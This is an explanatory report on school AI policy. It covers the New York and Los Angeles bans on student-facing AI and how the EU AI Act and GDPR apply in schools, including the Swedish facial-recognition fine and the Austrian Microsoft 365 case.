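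The design of the policy also suggests that privacy was not the city's main concern. The stricter rules stop at eighth grade, though a tenth-grader's essay can be as private as a seventh-grader's. A teacher who uses AI to analyse a whole class's work can also send a company more student data than a child who asks a chatbot about fractions. A city mainly worried about privacy would probably have restricted teachers too, and started with the problems the auditors found, which affect all software.

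Privacy mattered more in the campaign than in the result. The petitioners' most specific complaint was about Amira, a reading tutor that collects children's voices. They said schools were using it without parents' input, although under state guidance schools should not let companies collect biometric data without that input. The city switched off the AI in Amira and other products.

Bias received the least attention. The petitioners gave it one sentence, the council members did not mention it, and the city's approval process does not yet test for it.

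In Los Angeles, the moratorium grew out of the screen-time vote. Local campaigners argued that nobody had yet shown that the technology was safe or improved learning. Administrators did not cite Ed's failure as a reason for the ban.

The evidence about learning is more mixed than either campaign suggested. Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026) reports that some studies found gains from personalised AI tutors, while others linked writing essays with AI to weaker critical thinking. The New York petitioners wrote that using AI "rewires your brain", but the study they cited found less brain activity in students while they were writing an essay with AI, which does not show a lasting change.

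### Unequal, unprepared and unprotected

Jean-Claude Brizard, who leads Digital Promise, a nonprofit that works on technology and equity, thinks the ban will hurt poor children most. He told Klein that better-off parents will give their children AI at home and other children will miss out.

This objection depends on whether AI helps young children learn. If an AI tutor teaches fractions well, a ban most hurts families that cannot afford a replacement. If chatbots weaken children's thinking, the ban protects children who would have used them only at school. Mamdani responded by comparing AI to a stove, saying a six-year-old is too young to use one but a 16-year-old is ready to learn.

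That answer is weaker for high school students. Most New York students in grades 9 to 12 are guaranteed only 90 minutes a year of teaching about AI. Julie Samuels, who heads the industry group Tech:NYC and sits on the city's advisory panel, welcomed the policy but wants more time for AI tools in career courses. The objection is stronger in Los Angeles, where the ban includes students about to start work or college.

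Bans may also push students towards personal accounts. Ross (2026), in *What Do the NYC and LAUSD AI Moratoriums Mean*, points out that students can still open ChatGPT or Gemini at home. New York law requires every vendor that works with the schools to sign an agreement on student data, but no such agreement covers a student's own chatbot account. Students in Los Angeles have a further reason to use personal accounts, because logging out of the school account lets them avoid being tracked.

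Nobody has published figures on how many students have switched from approved to unapproved tools. Many were presumably using personal accounts for homework long before September, and the ban does not make that use any riskier. It would reduce privacy only for students who switched, which is more likely in Los Angeles, where teenagers had approved tools before the ban.

Some critics wanted a stricter policy. The AI Moratorium Coalition, which had campaigned for two years, called the high school pilots "dangerous" and objected that students had no clear way to opt in or out, according to K-12 Dive. Keri Rodrigues, president of the National Parents Union, complained that the city had promised parents a voice and then presented them with a finished policy.

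Erin Mote, who leads the education nonprofit InnovateEDU, was more hopeful that the pilots would show which tools help students. They may not show much this year, because high schools apply to take part, so the pilot classes may have more enthusiastic teachers than other classes. The pilots also had not started by early October, and the advisory panel must report in April 2027, which leaves about six months of results at most. The city could learn more by randomly selecting schools from those that apply and comparing the selected schools with those it turns down.

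### Can a district switch AI off?

Generative AI is now part of so much ordinary software that a complete ban may be impossible. In *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (Klein, 2026), Stanford education professor Victor Lee says the technology is "hard to disentangle" from older features such as predictive text. Canva and PowerPoint use it to suggest layouts, and some translation and read-aloud tools depend on it. A strict ban could take away tools that English learners need, which is one reason New York wrote exceptions into its ban.

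Los Angeles at first told students not to interact with the AI summaries above Google's results, but students could not avoid seeing them. In November, the district hid the summaries on school devices. Students doing research will still find AI-written text on other websites, often without a label.

New York also has to know which AI products its schools use. Chalkbeat's *NYC's new school AI ban explained* (2026) reported that the list of affected tools was still unclear days before classes began. Asked whether the city now had a list of the AI products in its schools, Mamdani said it had catalogued those it was discontinuing and the five it was allowing. These lists are not the school-by-school inventory the auditors wanted, so both could omit a product that one principal bought independently.

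Kelly Clancy, a New York parent who leads Parents for AI Caution in Educational Spaces, says it is "a lazy argument" to claim that AI is everywhere, so schools should not try to ban it. She thinks restrictions can push companies to remove the worst features. Google's promise in November to switch off its school AI tools by default fits her view, though the promise does not cover Search. Meg Leta Jones, a Georgetown University professor who studies technology and families, also believes districts can turn off the most troubling features, but she would rather let individual schools or communities decide.

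Clancy's argument is persuasive because an incomplete ban can still be useful. Blocking chatbots that write essays probably achieves most of what the campaigners wanted, even if slide-design software still uses AI. Teachers will have to handle the harder cases. *NYC students face AI ban in new school year* (Gould, 2026) reported that principals and teachers had about a week to prepare for checking software and making students comply.

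### Teachers and unions

Weingarten, the AFT's president, supported the New York policy on the day it was announced. The policy goes further than her May proposal, which would have banned student-facing AI only in elementary schools. The UFT, the AFT's New York affiliate, did not appear at the press conference. When asked whether there was a reason for the union's absence, Mamdani said no.

Some teachers had campaigned for the pause. Several members of MORE, a caucus within the local union, signed Haimson's petition, including a third-grade teacher and an early childhood educator. Council Member Lincoln Restler said that children at one school were learning to read by talking to AI programs that neither the teachers nor the principal had wanted. Los Angeles teachers helped lead Schools Beyond Screens, the group that pressed for the screen-time limits and celebrated the moratorium.

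These are activists, and there appears to be no published survey of teachers' views in either city. The bans are also weak evidence of teachers' own willingness to use AI, because neither district barred teachers from using it.

### The first three months

Some New York students want teachers to give up AI too. *AI wary NYC students say the tech is still sneaking into classrooms* (Gould, 2026) describes students who had caught staff using it for slideshows, quizzes and schoolwide emails. Juno Hayes, a 17-year-old senior and coalition member, returned to school to find a large AI-generated poster of the school's hawk mascot. The staff appear to have followed the rules. Still, a teacher who used AI quietly last year may now have to defend it to students who aren't allowed to use it, which might discourage some teachers more than a privacy policy would.

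Neither district has published figures on compliance, learning or students' use of personal accounts. New York is relying on principals and teachers to enforce the ban, and Mamdani named no penalty when reporters asked about students and teachers who break it. Los Angeles can enforce its ban with blocking software, but only on its own devices. Its AI committee next meets on December 9, and its recommendations are due by the end of the school year.

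Other places have adopted or are considering similar limits. By September, Utah had barred schools from grading students' work with AI, and candidates for Chicago's school board were pledging a three-year moratorium. New York's advisory panel is due to make its recommendations around April 2027, a month before the comptroller's auditors plan to return, a year after their first report. The city will therefore have to decide what to do next before it knows whether its data protection has improved.

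## The European Union's AI Act in schools

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI according to what it is used for, whereas New York and Los Angeles restricted it mainly according to who uses it. The Act bans a few uses, sets strict requirements for those it classifies as high-risk, and leaves most others alone. The bans already apply, but in 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk requirements to December 2027. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has governed personal data in schools since 2018.

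### The ban on reading students' emotions

Since February 2025 the Act has banned AI that infers people's emotions at work or in education, as the European Commission's *AI Act* explains. The ban covers both selling and using a system for that purpose, according to Inside Global Tech's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025). WSGR Data Advisor's *EU Commission Issues Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Under EU AI Act* (2025) gives the Commission's example of a school that uses such a system to infer students' interest and attention.

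The law firm Freshfields attributes the ban on emotion recognition to the imbalance of power in workplaces and schools. A student can't easily refuse a camera that the school has installed. The ban covers states such as anger, sadness and happiness, but not fatigue or pain. Biometric Update's *EU issues guidelines clarifying banned AI uses* reports that, under the guidelines, software may detect that a student is smiling but may not conclude that the student is happy.

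*Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices in Education*, from EPALE, the Commission's adult-learning platform, notes medical and safety exceptions to the ban on emotion recognition. A school could presumably use it as part of a student's medical treatment, but a general concern for wellbeing would probably not be enough.

Freshfields explains that the ban applies only to systems that use biometric data, such as a face or a voice. It does not cover software that guesses a student's mood from the words of an email, so an American monitoring product that scores students' "wellness" from their writing could probably do the same in Europe without breaking this rule.

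### Which school uses are high-risk

The Act lists four kinds of educational software as high-risk. They are systems that:

- decide who gets into a school or course, or which school a student goes to
- evaluate what students have learned, including when the result steers what they study next
- assess what level of education a student should receive
- watch for forbidden behaviour during tests

A system on this list is exempt from the high-risk duties if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only does a narrow preparatory task. A system is never exempt if it profiles people, meaning that it uses their data to judge things such as their performance or behaviour.

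Digital Watch's *AI education guidelines updated by European Commission* says that software for behavioural monitoring and progress tracking may also be high-risk. The Act's wording on monitoring mentions only tests, so the education list probably does not cover software that scans students' messages all year. It is also unclear whether the list covers AI-writing detectors, though a detector that a school runs on an exam fits the wording much better than one that a teacher uses on homework.

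None of these duties apply to tools that plan lessons, write worksheets or translate letters to parents. Such tools may still have to meet the Act's transparency rules, which require providers to tell people that they are dealing with AI. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that these rules took effect on August 2, 2026, so they already apply to a tutoring chatbot.

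### What vendors and schools must do

The Act gives most of the duties to the vendor, which it calls the provider. The provider must manage risks throughout the product's life and meet several requirements before selling it. The table shows how these requirements apply to software that marks essays.

| Requirement | What the vendor would have to show |
|---|---|
| Data quality | The essays used in training suitably represent the students whose work the software will mark, and the vendor has looked for bias |
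| Documentation | Authorities can inspect a technical file, and the software keeps logs of its operation |
| Human oversight | A teacher can understand the software's limits, reject its marks and stop it |
| Accuracy | The instructions state how accurate the marks are, and the software copes with errors and tampering |

A school that uses a high-risk AI system is its "deployer", and must follow the vendor's instructions and assign oversight to someone with the training and authority to do it. If the school controls the input data, it must check that the data suits the system's purpose. It must also watch for problems, report serious ones and keep the system's logs for at least six months. It must tell students when it uses the system to make or help make decisions about them, and tell staff before using it on them at work. A public school must also register its use of the system and assess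 the possible effects on people's fundamental rights before it starts.

These requirements go further on bias than FERPA or COPPA, but the Act sets no maximum error rate or maximum gap between groups. A vendor could document a two-point penalty for second-language writers and explain why it considers the penalty acceptable, and schools would have to notice the problem themselves.

Testing for such a gap often requires data on ethnicity or disability, which the GDPR tightly restricts. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the 2026 amendments widened the legal basis for processing data to detect bias.

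### When the duties begin

The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. On June 16, the European Parliament voted 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, for amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026) postpones the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, which include the four educational uses, to December 2, 2027. The amendments took effect on July 27, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

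The delay covers schools as well as vendors. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* specifies that the delay applies to the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, which contain the duties of both groups. The ban on emotion recognition was already in force, and the delay does not affect it.

Parliament postponed the duties because the technical standards were not ready. A vendor that meets an official standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the law, so without standards it has to decide for itself which essays count as "sufficiently representative". The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still developing the others.

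A further delay is therefore possible. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and argues that the EU only bought itself time. Raposo objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, so people who want stronger protection for students may agree with this criticism of the changes but oppose loosening the requirements.

As adopted in 2024, the Act exempted high-risk systems already on the market before its requirements took effect, unless their design later changed significantly. It gave providers and users of systems meant for public authorities until August 2030 to comply. A state school could therefore keep using an old marking program well after a new competitor had to meet the full requirements.

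### One essay tool, two uses

Suppose a French school licenses software that comments on essays and marks them out of 20. In October, students try it on practice drafts. In June, a teacher enters its marks in the reports that help decide which course each student takes next.

The June use is plainly high-risk, since the marks evaluate learning and affect what education a student can get. The October use is harder to classify. Comments that a student is free to ignore probably pose too little risk to trigger the duties. But if the software stores each practice mark and uses the record to choose the student's next exercises, it is evaluating learning to steer it, which is on the Act's list. It may also be profiling the student, in which case the exemption does not apply.

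The vendor's stated purpose also matters. Mills (2026) notes in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* that an organisation repurposing someone else's AI for a high-risk use takes on the provider's duties.

| How the school uses the tool | Likely status | Who must show that the marking meets the requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Comments on practice drafts | Probably not high-risk | Nobody, under these rules |
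| Final grades, with software sold for grading | High-risk | The vendor |
| Final grades, with software sold only for practice | High-risk | The school |

Few schools could write a technical file on a language model they did not build. They could face the same problem if they approved teachers' use of a general chatbot for final grades. The rule gives head teachers a strong reason to forbid this and to check what a contract says the software is for.

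The Act also requires vendors to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can stay alert to automation bias. That may help a teacher catch an obviously wrong mark, but students would still depend on the vendor's own testing to find a small gap between groups.

### Facial recognition in a Swedish classroom

The GDPR was applied to classroom facial recognition well before the AI Act existed. Anderstorp, an upper secondary school in Skellefteå, northern Sweden, spent three weeks testing the technology for attendance. A camera filmed 22 students as they entered a classroom, and software compared their faces with photographs taken beforehand. The local school board said that taking the register by hand used ten minutes a lesson and that the technology would save the school 17,280 hours a year.

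Sweden's data protection authority, Datainspektionen, learned of the test from the media and ruled against the board in *Tillsyn enligt EU:s dataskyddsförordning 2016/679* (2019). It did so even though guardians had given explicit consent, students could opt out, and the data stayed on an offline computer in a locked cupboard.

The central issue was consent, which the GDPR requires people to give freely. The authority reasoned that students depend on the school for their grades, student funding and future prospects. It suggested that consent might work for school photographs but not for attendance, which is compulsory and has consequences for the student. In Skellefteå even the parents' consent was not enough, whereas COPPA sometimes allows American schools to consent to data collection on parents' behalf.

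The board also argued that it had a legal duty to record attendance. The authority agreed, but found that no law allowed the board to do so with biometric data, which the GDPR treats as especially sensitive. The cameras were also disproportionate, because schools can take attendance in less intrusive ways. The board had decided that it did not need a special risk assessment and had not consulted the authority beforehand, but the GDPR has no exception for pilots.

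The Swedish Authority for Privacy Protection fined the board 200,000 kronor (about €20,000), according to its *Facial recognition in school renders Sweden's first GDPR fine* (2019). It kept the fine to 2% of the maximum for a public body partly because the test was short and involved few students. The board hoped to continue using facial recognition, but the authority warned that this would probably be illegal. An appeal court in Stockholm upheld the fine in June 2021, according to MLex's *Facial recognition usage by Swedish school* (2021).

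The decision did not deal with bias, although the board had noted in its own project document that a headscarf could make recognition fail. A similar system would probably now be subject to the AI Act as well, because the Act also lists remote biometric identification as high-risk.

### Microsoft 365 in an Austrian school

The Austrian case involved ordinary office software. In 2018 the head of a state secondary school chose Microsoft 365 Education from several cloud services offered by the education ministry. The school gave a student an email address and online storage. In 2023 the student's father asked what data the software was processing about her and received incomplete answers. Microsoft referred him to the operator of the software. In June 2024 the privacy organisation noyb filed a complaint on the student's behalf.

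The Datenschutzbehörde (2025), Austria's data protection authority, decided the case that October. The student's side had shown that the software set cookies, small files that can track what a user does, without her consent. Its logs also contained traces of LinkedIn, OpenAI and the advertising company Xandr, and nobody had explained why.

Much of the decision is about who was responsible. Microsoft's American parent company argued that it only processed data for its customers, as a subcontractor of its Irish subsidiary. But Microsoft's information for Austrian schools listed purposes such as "business modelling" and improving energy efficiency. The authority concluded that the company pursued these purposes in its own interest, which made it directly answerable to the student. It held the school and the ministry jointly responsible for using the software, and dismissed the complaint against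 the regional education office, which had no influence over the software.

The authority found that the school, the ministry and Microsoft had all violated the student's right of access to her data. It gave Microsoft four weeks to hand over the data it had used for its own purposes and to explain those purposes in language a minor could understand. The school and the ministry had ten weeks to supply their part, and all three had to find and delete any remaining data from unnecessary cookies. The authority imposed no fine. It also found nothing unlawful in Microsoft 365 when the software processes data only for school purposes, so schools did not have to stop using it.

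noyb's *C079-01 Microsoft Corporation*, the organisation's case log, records that Microsoft appealed in November 2025 and lists the case as pending. In January 2026 the authority decided a second complaint, which dealt with the cookies themselves, and ordered Microsoft to stop using unnecessary ones on the student without consent (noyb (2026)). Microsoft had argued that it evaluated the data only under pseudonyms, for statistics. According to heise online's *Not allowed*, the authority answered that the personal data had already reached Microsoft by the time it removed the identifying details. Microsoft maintains that schools can use the product lawfully.

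Neither the school nor the ministry could say which cookies the software set or what "business modelling" meant. The authority had the impression that Microsoft had not told the ministry everything during contract negotiations. American schools face a similar difficulty under FERPA, because they are supposed to have direct control over software whose workings they cannot see.

### Enforcement and small schools

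National authorities enforce the AI Act, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes their work as highly fragmented. Since August 2025 they have been able to punish banned practices with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Each country decides how far the fines apply to public bodies, so a state school could be fined in one country but not in another. Anyone can complain to an authority, but the process can be slow. The first Austrian decision took 16 months and depended on a determined father and an organisation with its own lawyers.

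Small schools will find the duties hardest. Austria's roughly 6,000 schools average about 200 students each, and a school that size is unlikely to employ anyone who can assess an algorithm's effect on fundamental rights. noyb's *Microsoft violates children's privacy* argues that schools face take-it-or-leave-it terms while carrying most of the legal risk. noyb was a party to the dispute, but the authority's findings largely support its argument, since even a ministry negotiating for the whole country did not get full information.

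A ministry could still assess each product once and share the result, sparing thousands of schools the same work. Schools can also ask for advice first. In *Sanktionsavgift för skola som använde ansiktsigenkänning*, a legal commentary on the Swedish case, Melander acknowledges that the law is very complex but argues that the board could have avoided the fine by consulting the authority.

### Do the rules reassure teachers?

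The six-country survey on trust, the best European evidence described so far, offers little sign that privacy law reassures teachers. Norway is outside the EU but applies the GDPR, yet its teachers reported about as much concern about classroom AI, and as little trust in it, as teachers in the United States, which has no equivalent law. The samples were small and unrepresentative, and researchers finished the survey before the EU adopted the AI Act, so it does not measure the Act's effect.

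Legal risk could also deter schools from using AI. Computer Weekly's *Sweden's first GDPR fine sets regulatory tone* reports that, after the Swedish fine, some people feared organisations would become more cautious about digital technology. That fear was about organisations in general, and a cautious school may choose another product rather than avoid AI.

The AI Act's effect on teachers will probably depend on the task. Grading with AI will involve training, logs and a review of each mark, while planning a lesson will involve no new paperwork. Some teachers may welcome a tool whose vendor has had to state its accuracy, while others may go back to marking by hand or use an unapproved chatbot without telling the school. Researchers could begin to separate these effects by recording how the same teachers use AI for planning and for grading before and after December 2027.
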